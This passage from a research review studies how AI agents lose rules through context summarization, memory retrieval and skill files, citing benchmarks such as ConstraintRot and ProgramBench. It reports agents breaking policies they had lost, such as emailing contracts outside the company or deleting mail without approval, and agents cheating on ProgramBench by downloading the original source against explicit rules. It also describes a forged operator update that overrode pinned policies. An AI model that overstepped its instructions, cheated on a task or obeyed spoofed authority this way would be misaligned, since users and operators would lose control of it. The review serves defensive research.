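Chen's benchmark, ConstraintRot, tests whether the agent still follows a policy after its context is summarized, while CONPACT mainly measures what the summary contains. Each ConstraintRot session begins with a company policy and continues with harmless work until the harness compacts the history. The user then makes a request that would normally lead the agent to break the policy, such as asking it to email a contract to a lawyer outside the company. A script checks the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect, so the violation count doesn't depend on a judge model.

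Chen tested nine policies on seven models, with three runs of each combination. With the full history in context, no agent broke a policy. After one compaction, agents broke the policy in 30% of runs. The rate was 59% for both DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5, 41% for GPT-5.4-mini, 30% for Qwen3.6, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and zero for GLM-5.1. Chen deliberately set a tight word limit for the summaries, so a harness that allows longer ones should lose fewer policies.

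Agents obeyed every policy that survived in the summary but broke dropped ones in 38% of 315 runs. Some of these runs contained text that Chen had added to make the loss more likely, but a separate check on 81 compacted contexts gave similar violation rates of 0% when the policy survived and 40% when it was dropped. The rates for dropped policies are not far below the no-rule baseline of 47%. Restoring the policy in the GLM-5.1 test showed that the missing text caused the violations.

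An agent's apparent reliability may be due to the model that writes its summaries. Chen tested this by giving three models each other's summaries, using five of the policies and 15 runs per combination.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM seldom broke a policy when it worked from its own summary, but did so in about half of the runs with a summary from DeepSeek or Claude. Chen concludes that violations depend on the model that wrote the summary, not on the agent. The table supports the first claim better than the second. Averaged across agents, the violation rate was 60% with DeepSeek's summaries and 9% with GLM's. But the rate also varied by agent. Averaged across summaries, DeepSeek broke the policies in 55% of runs and Claude in 29%. Once a policy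 is lost, whether an agent breaks it depends on the model's own inclination to do what the policy forbade.

That inclination also explains why compaction increased violations of some policies more than others. Five of Chen's policies were arbitrary company rules, such as writing emails only in English or spending no more than $100, and violations of these rose by 50 percentage points on average. The other four matched general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's Social Security number, and violations of them rose by only 6 points. Agents never disclosed the number or disabled audit logging after compaction, with or without the policy in the summary, because their training already discourages such actions. A developer who tests an agent only with obviously dangerous requests could therefore find no violations even if the agent had lost every company-specific rule.

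Where a policy appears in the context can determine whether compaction increases violations. In tests with three models and the five company rules, Chen put the same policy in different parts of the context. Compaction didn't increase violations when the policy was in the system prompt, which the harness kept. Violations rose by 50 points when the policy was a user instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it was a tool result.

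The effect also appeared in software that developers already use. With DeepSeek-V4 as the agent, violations reached 65% in an agent built with the LangGraph framework, 95% with LangMem, a related summarization tool, and 100% in AutoGen, which in this setup dropped the oldest messages. These tests had only 20 runs each. Chen also found that violations rose from 0% to 78% over four successive compactions.

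### Longer tasks and real coding sessions

Salle and colleagues studied agents that had produced their own long histories while working under rules, whereas Chen's histories run to a few thousand tokens and CONPACT's have rules added afterwards. One of their benchmarks, ProgramBench, gives the agent a program's documentation and an executable whose code it can't read, and asks for a new program that behaves the same way. The first message sets three rules against cheating: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. The harness, OpenCode, replaced the whole history with a summary at each compaction, and its summarization prompt asked the model to include constraints that should persist.

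Claude Sonnet 5 judged which rules each summary still stated. A researcher labelled 110 summaries without seeing the model's verdicts and mostly agreed with them. In 16 of the 21 disagreements, the model was more lenient than the researcher about counting a rule as stated, so the reported losses are more likely to be too low than too high.

| Model | Summaries missing all three rules | Summaries missing at least one | Average number missing |
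|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 43% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 90% | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 80% | 99% | 2.73 |

The average number of missing rules rose from 0.92 after the first compaction to 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. Salle and colleagues attribute the increase to each summary building on earlier ones that had already lost rules. But part of it probably comes from the mix of models. At the lowest compaction threshold, GPT-5.3-Codex went through about 28 compactions per run and Claude Opus 4.6 about five, so the later averages mostly describe the GPT models, which lost more rules from the start.

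To study work directed by a person, the researchers used 44 sessions that included a compaction from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between people and coding agents. A model extracted 269 instructions that users had given before the compaction and that still applied, and a judge checked whether the next summary kept each one. The summaries kept 81% of them.

The summaries dropped process instructions and scope exclusions about six times as often as feature requirements. They lost 35.9% of process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of scope exclusions, such as leaving a certain file alone, but 6.2% of feature requirements, which describe what to build. An agent that describes its progress tends to restate feature requirements because they often leave traces in the code or the plan, but it has nothing to report about a file it left alone.

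### Whether lost rules led to cheating

Agents cheated in some of the ProgramBench runs, for example by downloading the original source code. Salle and colleagues say in their main text that cheating began before the first compaction, so rule loss can't explain why it started. Their appendix clearly supports this for only one model. In ten of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs where the agent broke a rule, it did so before any compaction, while the rules were still in its context. This typically happened within the first 30 or so of about 1,400 steps.

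The GPT models show the opposite order. Only one of GPT-5.4's 11 rule-breaking runs, and none of GPT-5.3-Codex's ten, broke a rule before the first compaction. In 15 of these 21 runs, the first violation came after a summary had dropped the rule that was broken. But these models dropped most rules at almost every compaction, so nearly anything they did later would have come after the loss of a rule.

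A better test compares rules that a summary dropped with rules that it kept. The researchers took the 60 runs with no violations before the first compaction and checked whether the agent broke each rule before the second. Agents broke dropped rules in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and kept rules in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). This difference could easily be due to chance. All 26 violations were of the ban on internet use, which agents broke in 1.8% of cases when the summary dropped it and 0.9% when the summary kept it.

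The evidence from real coding sessions is similarly uncertain. Half of the instructions that the summaries dropped never became relevant again. Agents violated 7 of the 24 that did, compared with 26 of the 137 relevant instructions that the summaries kept. For process instructions alone, agents violated 4 of 7 dropped instructions and 3 of 19 kept ones, a wider gap but one based on very few cases.

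These results are compatible with Chen's. In ConstraintRot, the forbidden request comes right after compaction, so the missing policy matters immediately. A ProgramBench agent may have no reason to go online between one compaction and the next, in which case losing the ban on going online has no effect. The harm from losing a rule depends on how often the agent later faces a situation where the rule applies, and on whether it would do the forbidden thing without the rule.

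Salle and colleagues also say that cheating might cause rule loss, since an agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to restate it in a summary. Their comparison excludes runs with early violations, so it doesn't test this possibility.

### Why the estimates range from 17% to 81%

Wang and colleagues found that compactors kept 17% of rules, while Salle and colleagues found that 81% of users' instructions survived. The largest reason for the gap is probably the model that wrote the summaries. On ProgramBench, where the harness, prompt and rules were the same for every model, the average summary kept 83% of the rules when Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it, 41% with GPT-5.4 and 9% with GPT-5.3-Codex. The SWE-chat sessions came from Anthropic's Claude Code, whereas CONPACT relied mainly on smaller open-weight models. CONPACT also included two methods that use no language model to write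 a summary, and these kept almost nothing.

The two studies also counted different things as rules. More than a third of the SWE-chat instructions were feature requirements, which describe the task itself. CONPACT excludes these by definition. The summaries kept about 64% of process instructions and scope exclusions, the SWE-chat categories closest to CONPACT's rules.

The sessions also differed. In CONPACT, the added rule was unrelated to the surrounding conversation, and neither the user nor the agent mentioned it again, while the instructions in SWE-chat concerned the work in progress. But realistic sessions alone don't produce high retention. The best compactor kept 28.6% of the 126 constraints that Wang and colleagues took from real software requests. All the compactors in that test were open-weight models or simple truncation and deletion methods, which again suggests that the summarizer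 matters most.

Differences between the judges account for a smaller part of the gap. CONPACT's judge counted a rule as kept only if the summary stated it as an instruction, while the SWE-chat judge also accepted a summary that clearly implied it. When Salle and colleagues repeated their analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the share of rules kept fell from 81% to 75.5%.

Neither figure shows how many rules survive summarization in general, so a developer who wants to know how many an agent will lose has to test that agent's summarizer and prompt with rules like the ones it will receive. Running CONPACT's 15 rules through Claude Code's summaries would show how much of the gap between the two figures comes from the summarizer.

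### Keeping rules outside the summary

Pinning, Chen's term for storing a rule separately and adding it back after every compaction, eliminated violations in ConstraintRot. The pinned policy took up only about 47 tokens. Pinning didn't make the agents too cautious. Three models completed 99% of similar tasks that the policy allowed when it was pinned, and 90% when it was only in the original context.

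Some products already reload certain rules after compaction. Claude Code reloads most of the material that was in context at the start of a session, and Anthropic advises users to put any rule that must survive compaction in the CLAUDE.md file at the root of the project. Compaction still summarizes rules that users type during the conversation and rules for particular files, which load only when the agent accesses those files. Developers who use Anthropic's API can pause it after each compaction and insert such rules themselves.

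Pinning requires identifying the rules first. Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each user message as it arrives and add any standing rule to a list. The model also receives the preceding reply, to help interpret phrases such as "do that going forward", and the existing list, to avoid adding duplicates. The harness attaches the list to every summary. The model found 90.3% of the rules in chat, 93.7% in tool use and 95.1% in research. Compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Processing a 100,000-token chat history took about 13 seconds in total.

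The extractor's advantage over a better summarizing prompt fits CONPACT's findings about length and distance. The extractor reads one short message at a time and checks it for one thing, while a summarizer must find the same sentence among 100,000 tokens and rank it against everything else.

The 90% figure may be optimistic for everyday use. Most of the test rules were probably easy to recognize, because they began with "For the rest of this session" and the extractor's instructions tell it to look for that kind of persistence. A user who writes "the client is nervous about dates" may also mean it as a rule, but a model looking for explicit instructions would probably miss it. Chen likewise limits pinning to rules that can be quoted. The extractor did worst on action rules, which include bans on sending or changing things without permission, and missed 17% of them in chat. It also reads only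 user messages, so it can't pick up a rule that the agent found in a handbook or on a web page.

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose a check after each compaction. A model compares the summary with the list of pinned rules, and the harness blocks or repairs any summary that has lost one. The check doesn't protect rules that were never on the list. A text search could confirm that a file name survived, but a summary may paraphrase a rule, so the check requires an extra model call. It also records which rules each compaction dropped, which an investigator would otherwise have to reconstruct from the logs.

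A harness can also replace old tool results with short placeholders and leave everything else, including the user's messages, unchanged. Shah and Kathrotia cite an earlier comparison in which agents solved as many software tasks with this method as with summarizing, at lower cost. The method suits agents whose context fills up mainly with tool results, but it removes any rule that the agent read in a document.

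Rules also change. Yue's instruction was to wait for her permission, so a pinned copy of it would have been out of date once she had approved a list of deletions. Wang and colleagues' extractor adds rules to its list, but they describe no step for removing a rule the user has withdrawn. If the harness accepts updates, it needs a way to verify who sent them. In one of Chen's tests, a message falsely claiming to be an operator's update led agents to break 17% of pinned policies, and labelling the policies as impossible to override only reduced this to 10%. Chen concludes that genuine updates need a channel outside the text the model reads.

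An accurate, current rule helps only if the agent can act on it later. Chen and CONPACT both tested the agent immediately after the harness restored the rule, but in the inbox experiment, some agents kept reading after the reminder and still deleted mail.

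## Retrieving the right entry from a memory store

Pinning suits a short list of rules. An agent that has collected hundreds of rules, preferences and facts over months can't fit them all in its context, so it keeps most of them in a memory store and retrieves a few at a time.

### How entries are written and ranked

Memory systems differ in what they store and how they search it. Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) compared common options in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*. Their simplest store keeps the conversation word for word, in chunks of three turns. In another, modelled on the Mem0 system, a language model extracts self-contained facts from each session, compares each fact with similar entries, and then adds it, updates an old entry or skips it. The third, modelled on MemGPT, keeps one summary paragraph per session.

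When a request arrives, the system uses it as a query and gives every entry a score. Most systems score by embedding similarity. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, 1,536 of them in this study, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

**similarity(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ × ‖m‖)**

Here q is the list for the query and m is the list for the memory entry. The score approaches 1 as the two lists point in the same direction. Keyword matching, whose standard formula is BM25, instead scores an entry by the words it shares with the query. A system can also combine the two methods and rerank the results. Yuan and colleagues took the ten best entries from each method and had a language model choose the best five.

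Only the top k entries reach the agent's context, where k is a number the developer sets, such as 5 or 20. If k is 5, the agent doesn't see a rule ranked sixth when it decides what to do.

### Why average relevance can hide a missing rule

Two standard measures describe the quality of a search:

**precision@k = relevant entries in the top k / k**

**recall@k = relevant entries in the top k / all relevant entries in the store**

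Suppose Yue's agent kept its notes in a memory store and she asked it to clear out her promotions folder. Five entries bear on the request: her rule about waiting for approval, and four notes on which shops' emails she likes to keep. Two search methods return different sets of five entries.

| Entries returned | Precision@5 | Recall@5 | Approval rule surfaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four shop notes, one unrelated entry | 80% | 80% | No |
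| The approval rule, one shop note, three unrelated entries | 40% | 40% | Yes |

The first search scores twice as high on both measures, but an agent that relies on it may delete mail without asking. An agent that relies on the second may draw up a poor list and then show it to Yue, who can correct it. For safety, the useful measure is recall of the one applicable rule, which is the share of governed decisions where the top k entries included that rule. If the rule can enter the context only through the store, this share is the surfacing rate.

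A good search can still have low precision. When only one entry in the store is relevant, precision@5 can't exceed 20%. In the best configuration that Yuan and colleagues tested, precision@5 was 29.4%, and the model still answered 81.1% of the questions correctly.

### What memory benchmarks have tested

LoCoMo (2024) made long conversations a standard test of memory. Two language-model agents, each with a persona and a timeline of life events, wrote the dialogues, and people then corrected inconsistencies, according to *Hippocampus* (2026). The conversations run to as many as 32 sessions, while earlier benchmarks stopped at five, according to *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026). Researchers often leave out the adversarial questions, which test whether a system admits that it lacks the information, and use the remaining 1,540. *AMA*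 (2026) classes 841 of these as single-hop, meaning one passage contains the answer. It also reports that the average conversation is about 16,600 tokens, short enough for a current model to read in full.

LongMemEval, also from 2024, uses histories of about 115,000 tokens. Its 500 questions cover finding a fact, combining sessions, reasoning about time, following updates and recognizing that information is missing.

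Both benchmarks test the system with questions about the past. Some benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 make the same kind of test longer or more detailed. For example, BEAM extends conversations to 10 million tokens, and HaluMem checks each memory operation for false content. Others change what the agent must do with a memory, such as choose the right tool call, apply a constraint that nobody mentions, or work out that an old entry no longer holds. These tests are closer to how an agent has to use rules, because a user who asks it to tidy a folder doesn't also ask which rules apply.

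### When the trigger doesn't resemble the rule

A question usually names its subject, which gives the search something to match. "What am I allergic to?" resembles a stored note about a tree-nut allergy, but a request for a macaron recipe doesn't, even though macarons contain almond flour. The language model can connect macarons with tree nuts, but the search selects entries before the model receives any of them.

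Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Keep It InMind*, measured the effect with 125 such pairs. They inserted each personal fact into a long series of conversations and, 38 sessions later, asked about it both directly and indirectly. They also asked the indirect question with the fact already in the model's context.

Six memory systems correctly answered between 76% and 100% of the direct questions, but at most 14.4% of the indirect ones. A plain embedding search over the raw conversation did best on the indirect questions, with 16%. With the needed fact already in its context, the model answered 84% of them correctly. Search was the main obstacle, since the six systems brought the fact into the context for at most 12% of the indirect questions. An embedding eight times larger improved this only slightly, and letting an agent search repeatedly, for up to 15 steps, didn't help much either. The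 agent still has to think of searching for a cat to find out that lilies are dangerous for this user.

The plain search with the smaller embedding retrieved the stored fact in one of the 125 tasks, but the judge model accepted 12 answers. At least 11 of those answers can't have depended on the stored fact, so they show roughly how often a model gives a suitable warning by default.

InMind consists of hard cases by design. The researchers began with 1,000 candidate pairs of facts and questions and discarded 700 in which the fact visibly resembled the question. TriggerBench selects for the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues report that in three of its task types, the rule and the trigger share no content words in over 94% of samples.

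*Memory That Looks Forward* (Groff, 2026) estimates how common such cases are. A language model wrote 48 dialogues, each with a commitment mentioned in passing and a later situation that made it relevant, without checking the wording against the search. Groff counted a dialogue as hard if the search ranked the commitment in the bottom half of all earlier turns. This happened in 17% of one batch and 29% of another, and Groff concludes that similarity is enough most of the time.

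That conclusion is too generous for a system that returns five entries, because it misses even a rule that ranks sixth. In the "easy" dialogues, the search put the commitment in the top five in only 55% of tasks, and in the hard ones it never did. Over all 96 tasks with an open commitment, it missed the commitment 57% of the time. The dialogues are synthetic and the embedding model was small, so a stronger search would probably do better.

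Agents can miss such constraints even when nothing needs to be retrieved. *Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) added implicit constraints to LoCoMo's conversations. In one, a speaker wants to avoid distractions before an exam and much later asks whether to start a new TV series. Mem0 scored 57% on LoCoMo's ordinary questions and 16% on those that depend on the added constraints. GPT-4o, the model behind Mem0 in this test, scored 63% and 21% with the whole conversation in its context. Perfect retrieval of the conversation would therefore have raised Mem0's score on the constraint questions by about five points. InMind's control gave a much higher score partly because it gave the model the decisive fact without the surrounding conversation.

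### Ranking entries by what will matter next

If the request doesn't resemble the rule, a system can search with text that does. In *Thinking Ahead* (Chopra, Chintalapudi and colleagues, 2026), a language model lists the steps that would follow from the request, then searches with each one. When a user asks to pre-order a game, the steps include checking the price and the payment options. Searching for those can reveal that the user has locked away the money for a trip. The model then revises the steps using the results and searches again, until a round turns up few new facts.

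On a benchmark of requests that resemble none of the facts they need, this method found 72% of the required facts. A plain search with the user's request found 58%, and the best of three other memory systems found 26%. Chopra and colleagues describe the result as nearly triple the strongest baseline, by which they mean the 26%. Compared with the plain search, the imagined steps added about 15 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from returning more facts, since the method collected about 35 on average and the plain search returned 20. The method also used four to five model calls per request.

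The method found every required fact for only a third of the requests. Incomplete retrieval matters for rules because they can depend on each other. An agent that retrieves "pay invoices from approved suppliers at once" but not "new suppliers need a second signature" may act with more confidence than one that retrieves neither rule.

Groff's method does the work in advance. A ledger lists open commitments, each with a date or a triggering condition and a link to the relevant memory entries. When the date arrives or the condition is met, the linked entries get a higher score:

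**score = similarity × (1 + 0.3 × b)**

The value of b is 1 for an entry linked to a commitment that now applies, and 0 for any other. An entry with b = 1 and a similarity of 0.40 would rise to 0.52 and overtake unrelated entries at 0.50. On the 22 hard tasks, the share in which the commitment ranked in the top five rose from 0% to 95.5%. The adjustment never boosted a commitment that the user had already fulfilled.

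This result assumes a perfect ledger, because Groff built it from the benchmark's own labels. Extracting commitments from conversation is the harder part. Recognizing triggers is also unreliable, as the keyword matcher recognized only 13 of 16 triggers that someone else had reworded. With a ledger, the system has to notice that a condition has been met instead of ranking entries, though a developer can write and test conditions for a small number of important rules.

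A system can also include some entries in every prompt. In a further test on InMind, a model maintained a profile of the user in a file of at most 200 lines, and the harness put the whole file into each prompt. The score on indirect questions rose to 68.8%. The same setup answered 98.4% of the direct questions correctly, so the file had kept almost all of the facts. Most of the remaining errors on indirect questions therefore occurred with the needed fact in the context, as when an agent fails to recall a rule that is in its context.

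A permanent file has limited space, so its contents must be chosen. MemoryOS, one of the six systems, includes a user profile with every request, but the decisive fact reached the context for no more than 7.2% of the indirect questions. Facts about a user are hard to sort because even a detail such as owning a cat may matter later. Explicit prohibitions are easier to identify, so the harness can keep them in the permanent file and leave background and rules for rare situations in the searchable store.

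### Entries that lose their conditions

A search can return the right entry but not the full rule if the entry no longer says when the rule applies. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests for such losses. In one case, a character named Thorne builds clockwork figures only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The memory system stored that he builds them and that he keeps a motivation chart, but not the threshold. When asked whether Thorne would start one at 5 out of 10, the model replied "Probably not a full new build" and added that he might do a small related task.

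The same loss would turn "delete emails only after I approve the list" into "the user wants emails deleted". That entry would rank highly for the request to tidy a folder, and it would present the forbidden action as something the user wants, as the misleading summary did in the inbox experiment.

For each piece of information an answer needed, Garg and colleagues had a model check whether any trace of it was in the store, whether the entry kept the critical details, whether the search returned it, and whether the answer used it. They classified each error by the first check that failed. A person agreed with 98.4% of the classifications in a sample of 100 questions. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar sequence of preservation, access, utilization and effect.

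When a condition was spread over three separate sentences, all four memory systems lost it mainly when saving entries to memory. Retrieving more entries did little to fix these errors because the missing words were not in the store. Storing the conversation word for word avoids this loss but makes scattered information harder to find, and it did comparatively badly on tests that required several separate facts.

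Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, also looked for the earliest faulty operation in each of 160 failures from four memory systems. Mem0 tended to keep general information about the user and drop the details, and it sometimes changed an entry's date without changing its content. A wrong date could make an agent follow a withdrawn rule instead of its replacement. The researchers needed people to classify these failures. Their best automated method, running on GPT-5.4, identified the faulty operation in 46% of cases.

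### Studies that locate the errors

Yuan and colleagues tested all nine combinations of their three ways of writing and three ways of ranking on LoCoMo's 1,540 questions. A judge model sorted the wrong answers into three groups. An answer was a retrieval failure if the context lacked the information, either because the search missed it or because the store had lost the detail. It was a failure to use if it was wrong even though the context contained at least one relevant entry. A small third group of answers contradicted the retrieved entries.

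Retrieval failures occurred on 11% to 46% of all questions, and failures to use retrieved entries occurred on 4% to 8%. Changing the ranking method changed accuracy by 11 to 28 points, depending on how the system wrote its entries. Changing the writing method had a smaller effect. Raw chunks, which don't need a model to write them, did best with two of the three ranking methods.

These figures are shares of all questions. Dividing by the number of wrong answers gives a different impression, as the results for raw chunks show:

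| Ranking method | Retrieval failures, share of questions | Failures to use, share of questions | Failures to use, share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 35.3% | 5.1% | 13% |
| Embedding similarity | 15.8% | 5.4% | 24% |
| Both, with reranking | 11.4% | 6.2% | 33% |

Reranking barely changed how often the model misused the retrieved entries, but it removed so many other errors that misuse rose from an eighth of all errors to a third. A developer who saw only the last column might think that reranking had made the model worse at using its memory.

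Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested agents that had to act on a memory. In a typical task, a customer and the agent agree on a partial refund, the customer renegotiates the amount in a later session, and the agent has to issue the refund in a third session. A script checks whether the agent used the latest amount. Agents without memory never succeeded.

With embedding search and GPT-4.1-mini as the agent, the retrieved text included the latest value in 55 episodes, and the agent acted on it in 30 of them. Mishra and Mishra call the remaining share, 45%, the ignore rate. This figure is an upper bound because the script sometimes missed values that the agent had reformatted. A person checked 100 episodes from across the study and disagreed with the script on seven, all of them cases where the agent had used the value but the script had missed it.

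The search often returned the old value next to the new one with nothing to show which was current, and the agent picked the old one, averaged the two or asked, so "ignore" is also a misleading word for much of what happened. Systems that overwrite an old value when a new one arrives avoided most of these problems. On the same tasks, embedding search succeeded in 35% to 70% of episodes across three domains, compared with 75% to 100% for a store whose facts are updated. Rules that change also need to be overwritten, as Yue's would once she had approved a list.

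One stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, failed for a different reason. Given complete transcripts of the earlier sessions, it quoted the agreed refund in some episodes and then declined to pay it. It pointed out that the only record of the change was its own confirmations of what the customer had said, and asked for a supervisor. Mishra and Mishra consider this arguably correct. A test that counts only completed refunds would record it as a memory failure, although the agent had recalled the amount and applied its own standard for paying it.

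*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. In this benchmark, the agent often should not follow the memory it retrieves. In one task, the store contains the user's mistaken belief about a factual question. Other tasks include a preference that belongs to a different context, or evidence that contradicts what the user favours. The remaining tasks require the agent to follow an updated preference or use a valid one.

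Across three memory systems running on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, 61% to 62% of errors came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. Conflicting entries caused many of the errors. When the memory system Mem0 returned only the user's updated preference, the model answered 53% of the questions correctly, compared with 26% when Mem0 also returned the old preference. Accuracy also depended on the model. With A-Mem, another memory system, Qwen3-8B answered 24% of the updated-preference questions correctly and DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 73%.

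### Why the results disagree

Yuan and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the bottleneck, while Xiang and colleagues find that most errors come after it. The first study's headline figure is a share of all questions, and the second's is a share of errors. Yuan and colleagues classify 4% to 8% of questions as failures to use retrieved entries, which amounts to 8% to 33% of errors. The three systems in MemSyco-Bench averaged nearly 70% wrong answers over its five tasks, so their errors after retrieval come to about 42% of all cases. The difference between the studies is large by either measure.

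The refund study can be put on the same scale. Its success rates imply about 60 test episodes with embedding search, 30 of which failed. The latest value was in the context in 25 of those 30 failures.

| Test | Errors after retrieval, share of all cases | Share of errors | Share of cases with the information in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, LoCoMo questions | 4–8% | 8–33% | 6–10% |
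| Mishra and Mishra, updated values | about 42% | about 83% | 45% |
| Xiang and colleagues, MemSyco-Bench | about 42% | 61–62% | not reported |

The last column is the closest match to the input for the accounting formula for violations, since it shows how often the model fails once the information has been retrieved. The LoCoMo figure is calculated as if the model had the evidence whenever it answered correctly.

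The remaining differences reflect what each test makes difficult. In LoCoMo, the passage that answers a question is hard to find, but the question is easy to answer once the agent has it. MemSyco-Bench and the refund tasks put conflicting information in the store, so a successful search often returns that too. Xiang and colleagues examined LoCoMo, LongMemEval and two other benchmarks, and found that most wrong answers occurred when the context lacked sufficient evidence. These made up 47% to 66% of all samples, while wrong answers with sufficient evidence made up 6% to 14%.

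The studies also define successful retrieval differently. If a question needs two facts and the search finds only one, Yuan and colleagues can count a wrong answer as a failure to use what was retrieved, because the search returned a relevant entry. Mishra and Mishra require every current value but allow outdated ones beside them. *MemFail* would classify the entry about Thorne that lost its threshold as a writing error, while Yuan and colleagues would probably call it a retrieval failure.

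After retrieval, an agent can also make opposite errors. It can fail to apply a valid memory and pay an outdated refund, or apply a memory it should have set aside and repeat a user's false belief. Xiang and colleagues tested an instruction to use memory only when appropriate. With the full conversation in context, the instruction raised accuracy on conflicts between memory and evidence by about 32 points, but it lowered accuracy on tasks that called for a valid preference by 13 to 21 points across the setups they tested. A similar warning about stored rules could reduce false alarms but also make the agent neglect rules that apply.

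InMind provides the closest evidence on rules with unusual triggers, and there the search usually fails to find the relevant fact. A-Mem with the larger embedding retrieved the fact in 12% of cases and answered wrongly in 90%, so at most about 13% of its errors can have occurred after the fact was retrieved. The refund tasks provide better evidence on rules that the user has revised several times. In those tasks, the search usually succeeds, but the agent acts on the wrong version of the rule.

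## Stored lessons and skill files: whether agents open them and act on them

A memory search chooses entries for the model, but with skill files the model itself chooses, using only each skill's name and description. Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) explain in *Skill Roulette* that the procedure is in a file named SKILL.md, which enters the context only if the agent opens it.

Suppose Yue had put her approval rule in a skill named "Mailbox cleanup". An agent that already knows how to list and delete emails has little reason to open the skill. If it starts deleting emails without opening the skill, it won't have read the rule.

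A rule in a skill file can't surface more often than the agent opens the file in time. When a task needs several skills, the agent is less likely to open all of their files. Lee and colleagues calculate that an agent with an independent 60% chance of opening each of four skills would open all four about 13% of the time.

A skill's author can influence this first step only through the skill's name and description. Lee and colleagues cite a survey in which 26.4% of skills from public GitHub repositories had no description for an agent to choose by.

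### Files that are always loaded

The harness loads instruction files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md at the start of a session, so the agent gets their rules without having to decide to look for them. But every line takes up space in every call, even when it's irrelevant to the task. A skill takes up only a line or two until the agent needs it.

A clean comparison would put the same rule in both places and count the violations. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Demystifying Agent Skills*. Their agents completed 59.1% of command-line and other computer tasks without any earlier experience, 55.9% with cleaned-up records of earlier runs added to the context, and 61.9% with a skill file that a model had distilled from the same runs.

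Agents did better with the skill than with the records, even though they had to open the skill themselves. But the records were long and included failed attempts, and agents that received them ran out of time in 10.6% of runs, compared with 4.4% for agents with the skill. The experiment changed both the form of the text and its delivery, so it doesn't show that a one-line prohibition would work better in a skill file. An agent can't tell that it is missing such a line, which is another reason to keep short prohibitions in an always-loaded file.

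### How often agents open the right skill

Jiang and colleagues also gave agents folders of 5 to 100 skills, at least one of which matched the task. They tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in Google's Gemini CLI and GPT-5.4 in Codex. With 100 skills, the agents accessed a matching skill in 54% to 74% of cases, depending on the model and the other skills in the folder, so in the remaining cases they would not have seen a rule written in that skill.

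The agents also accessed many skills that didn't match the task. On average, the share of accessed skills that matched fell from 29.6% in folders of 5 to 3.3% in folders of 100. Codex was more selective than Gemini, with shares of 42.3% and 5.9% compared with Gemini's 16.9% and 0.7%. If each task has one matching skill, an agent that accesses every skill in the folder gets a share of 20% with 5 skills and 1% with 100. Gemini's figures are close to what we would expect if it accessed every skill in most runs and none in the others.

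When the researchers instead asked the agents to pick useful skills from 100 without doing the task, the agents included the right one in 70.5% to 85.2% of cases. So part of the problem seems to be that agents don't consult the list while they work. Picking was also harder when the other skills resembled the right one. In folders of 100 similar skills, about 44% of the agents' picks were right, compared with 78% when the skills were dissimilar.

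Adding skills to the folder did little harm to task completion, which was 36.4% with 5 skills and 39.3% with 100. Jiang and colleagues conclude that opening the exact skill was neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for completing a task, since related skills can also help. This is less reassuring for rules, because an agent may work out how to convert a file without the skill, but it can't work out that its employer requires a second signature on payments to new suppliers.

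### Skills that leave no trace in the answer

Cho and Park (2026), in *Skill Following*, studied what happens once the text of a skill is in the context. They gave 17 models short programming tasks and math problems, and ran each task twice, once with a tool for searching a small library of skills and once without it. Each search added the full text of the three best matches to the context, so the agent didn't have to choose from descriptions. They then calculated:

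**effect of skill use = (tasks rescued − tasks harmed) / tasks on which the agent retrieved a skill**

A rescued task is one that the model failed without the tool and passed with it, and a harmed task is the reverse. Agents choose when to search, so the tool's effect has to be measured by comparing results on the same tasks with and without it. On the 99 math problems where Llama-3.3-70B retrieved a skill, access to the tool rescued 3 answers and harmed 42, an effect of −39 points. The model still scored 14 points higher on those problems than on the ones where it retrieved nothing, because it had tended to search on easier problems.

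Its accuracy fell by about 44 points on the problems where it retrieved nothing, so the text of the skills can't explain most of the harm. Two other models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-lite, also lost 10 and 5 points on programming tasks when the search returned meaningless filler, and 16 and 18 points when it returned real skills.

DeepSeek and Gemini retrieved skills on 79% to 100% of the programming tasks, but only 14% to 19% of the resulting answers contained a name or code pattern from the retrieved text. Searching for names and patterns misses ideas that a model put in its own words. GPT-5.5 reviewed the same answers and classified 38% of DeepSeek's and 13% of Gemini's as making appropriate use of a skill. Among answers that had changed from right to wrong, it found no clear sign of the skill in 64% of DeepSeek's and 73% of Gemini's. In an audit by nine people, the majority agreed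 with GPT-5.5 in 84% of cases on whether an answer engaged with the skill at all, but agreement on the finer categories was modest.

The skills were in the context in these cases, but the study doesn't show whether the models failed to recall them or considered them and decided they weren't needed. Deciding against them would often be sensible, since the models could solve many of these tasks without help. Jiang and colleagues report a similar figure, with skill guidance "misapplied or ignored" in 10.0% of runs with a skill, but this label also combines two kinds of failure. A skill with an arbitrary requirement, such as an unusual file name, would give clearer evidence, because an agent that hadn't used the skill would almost never meet the requirement by chance.

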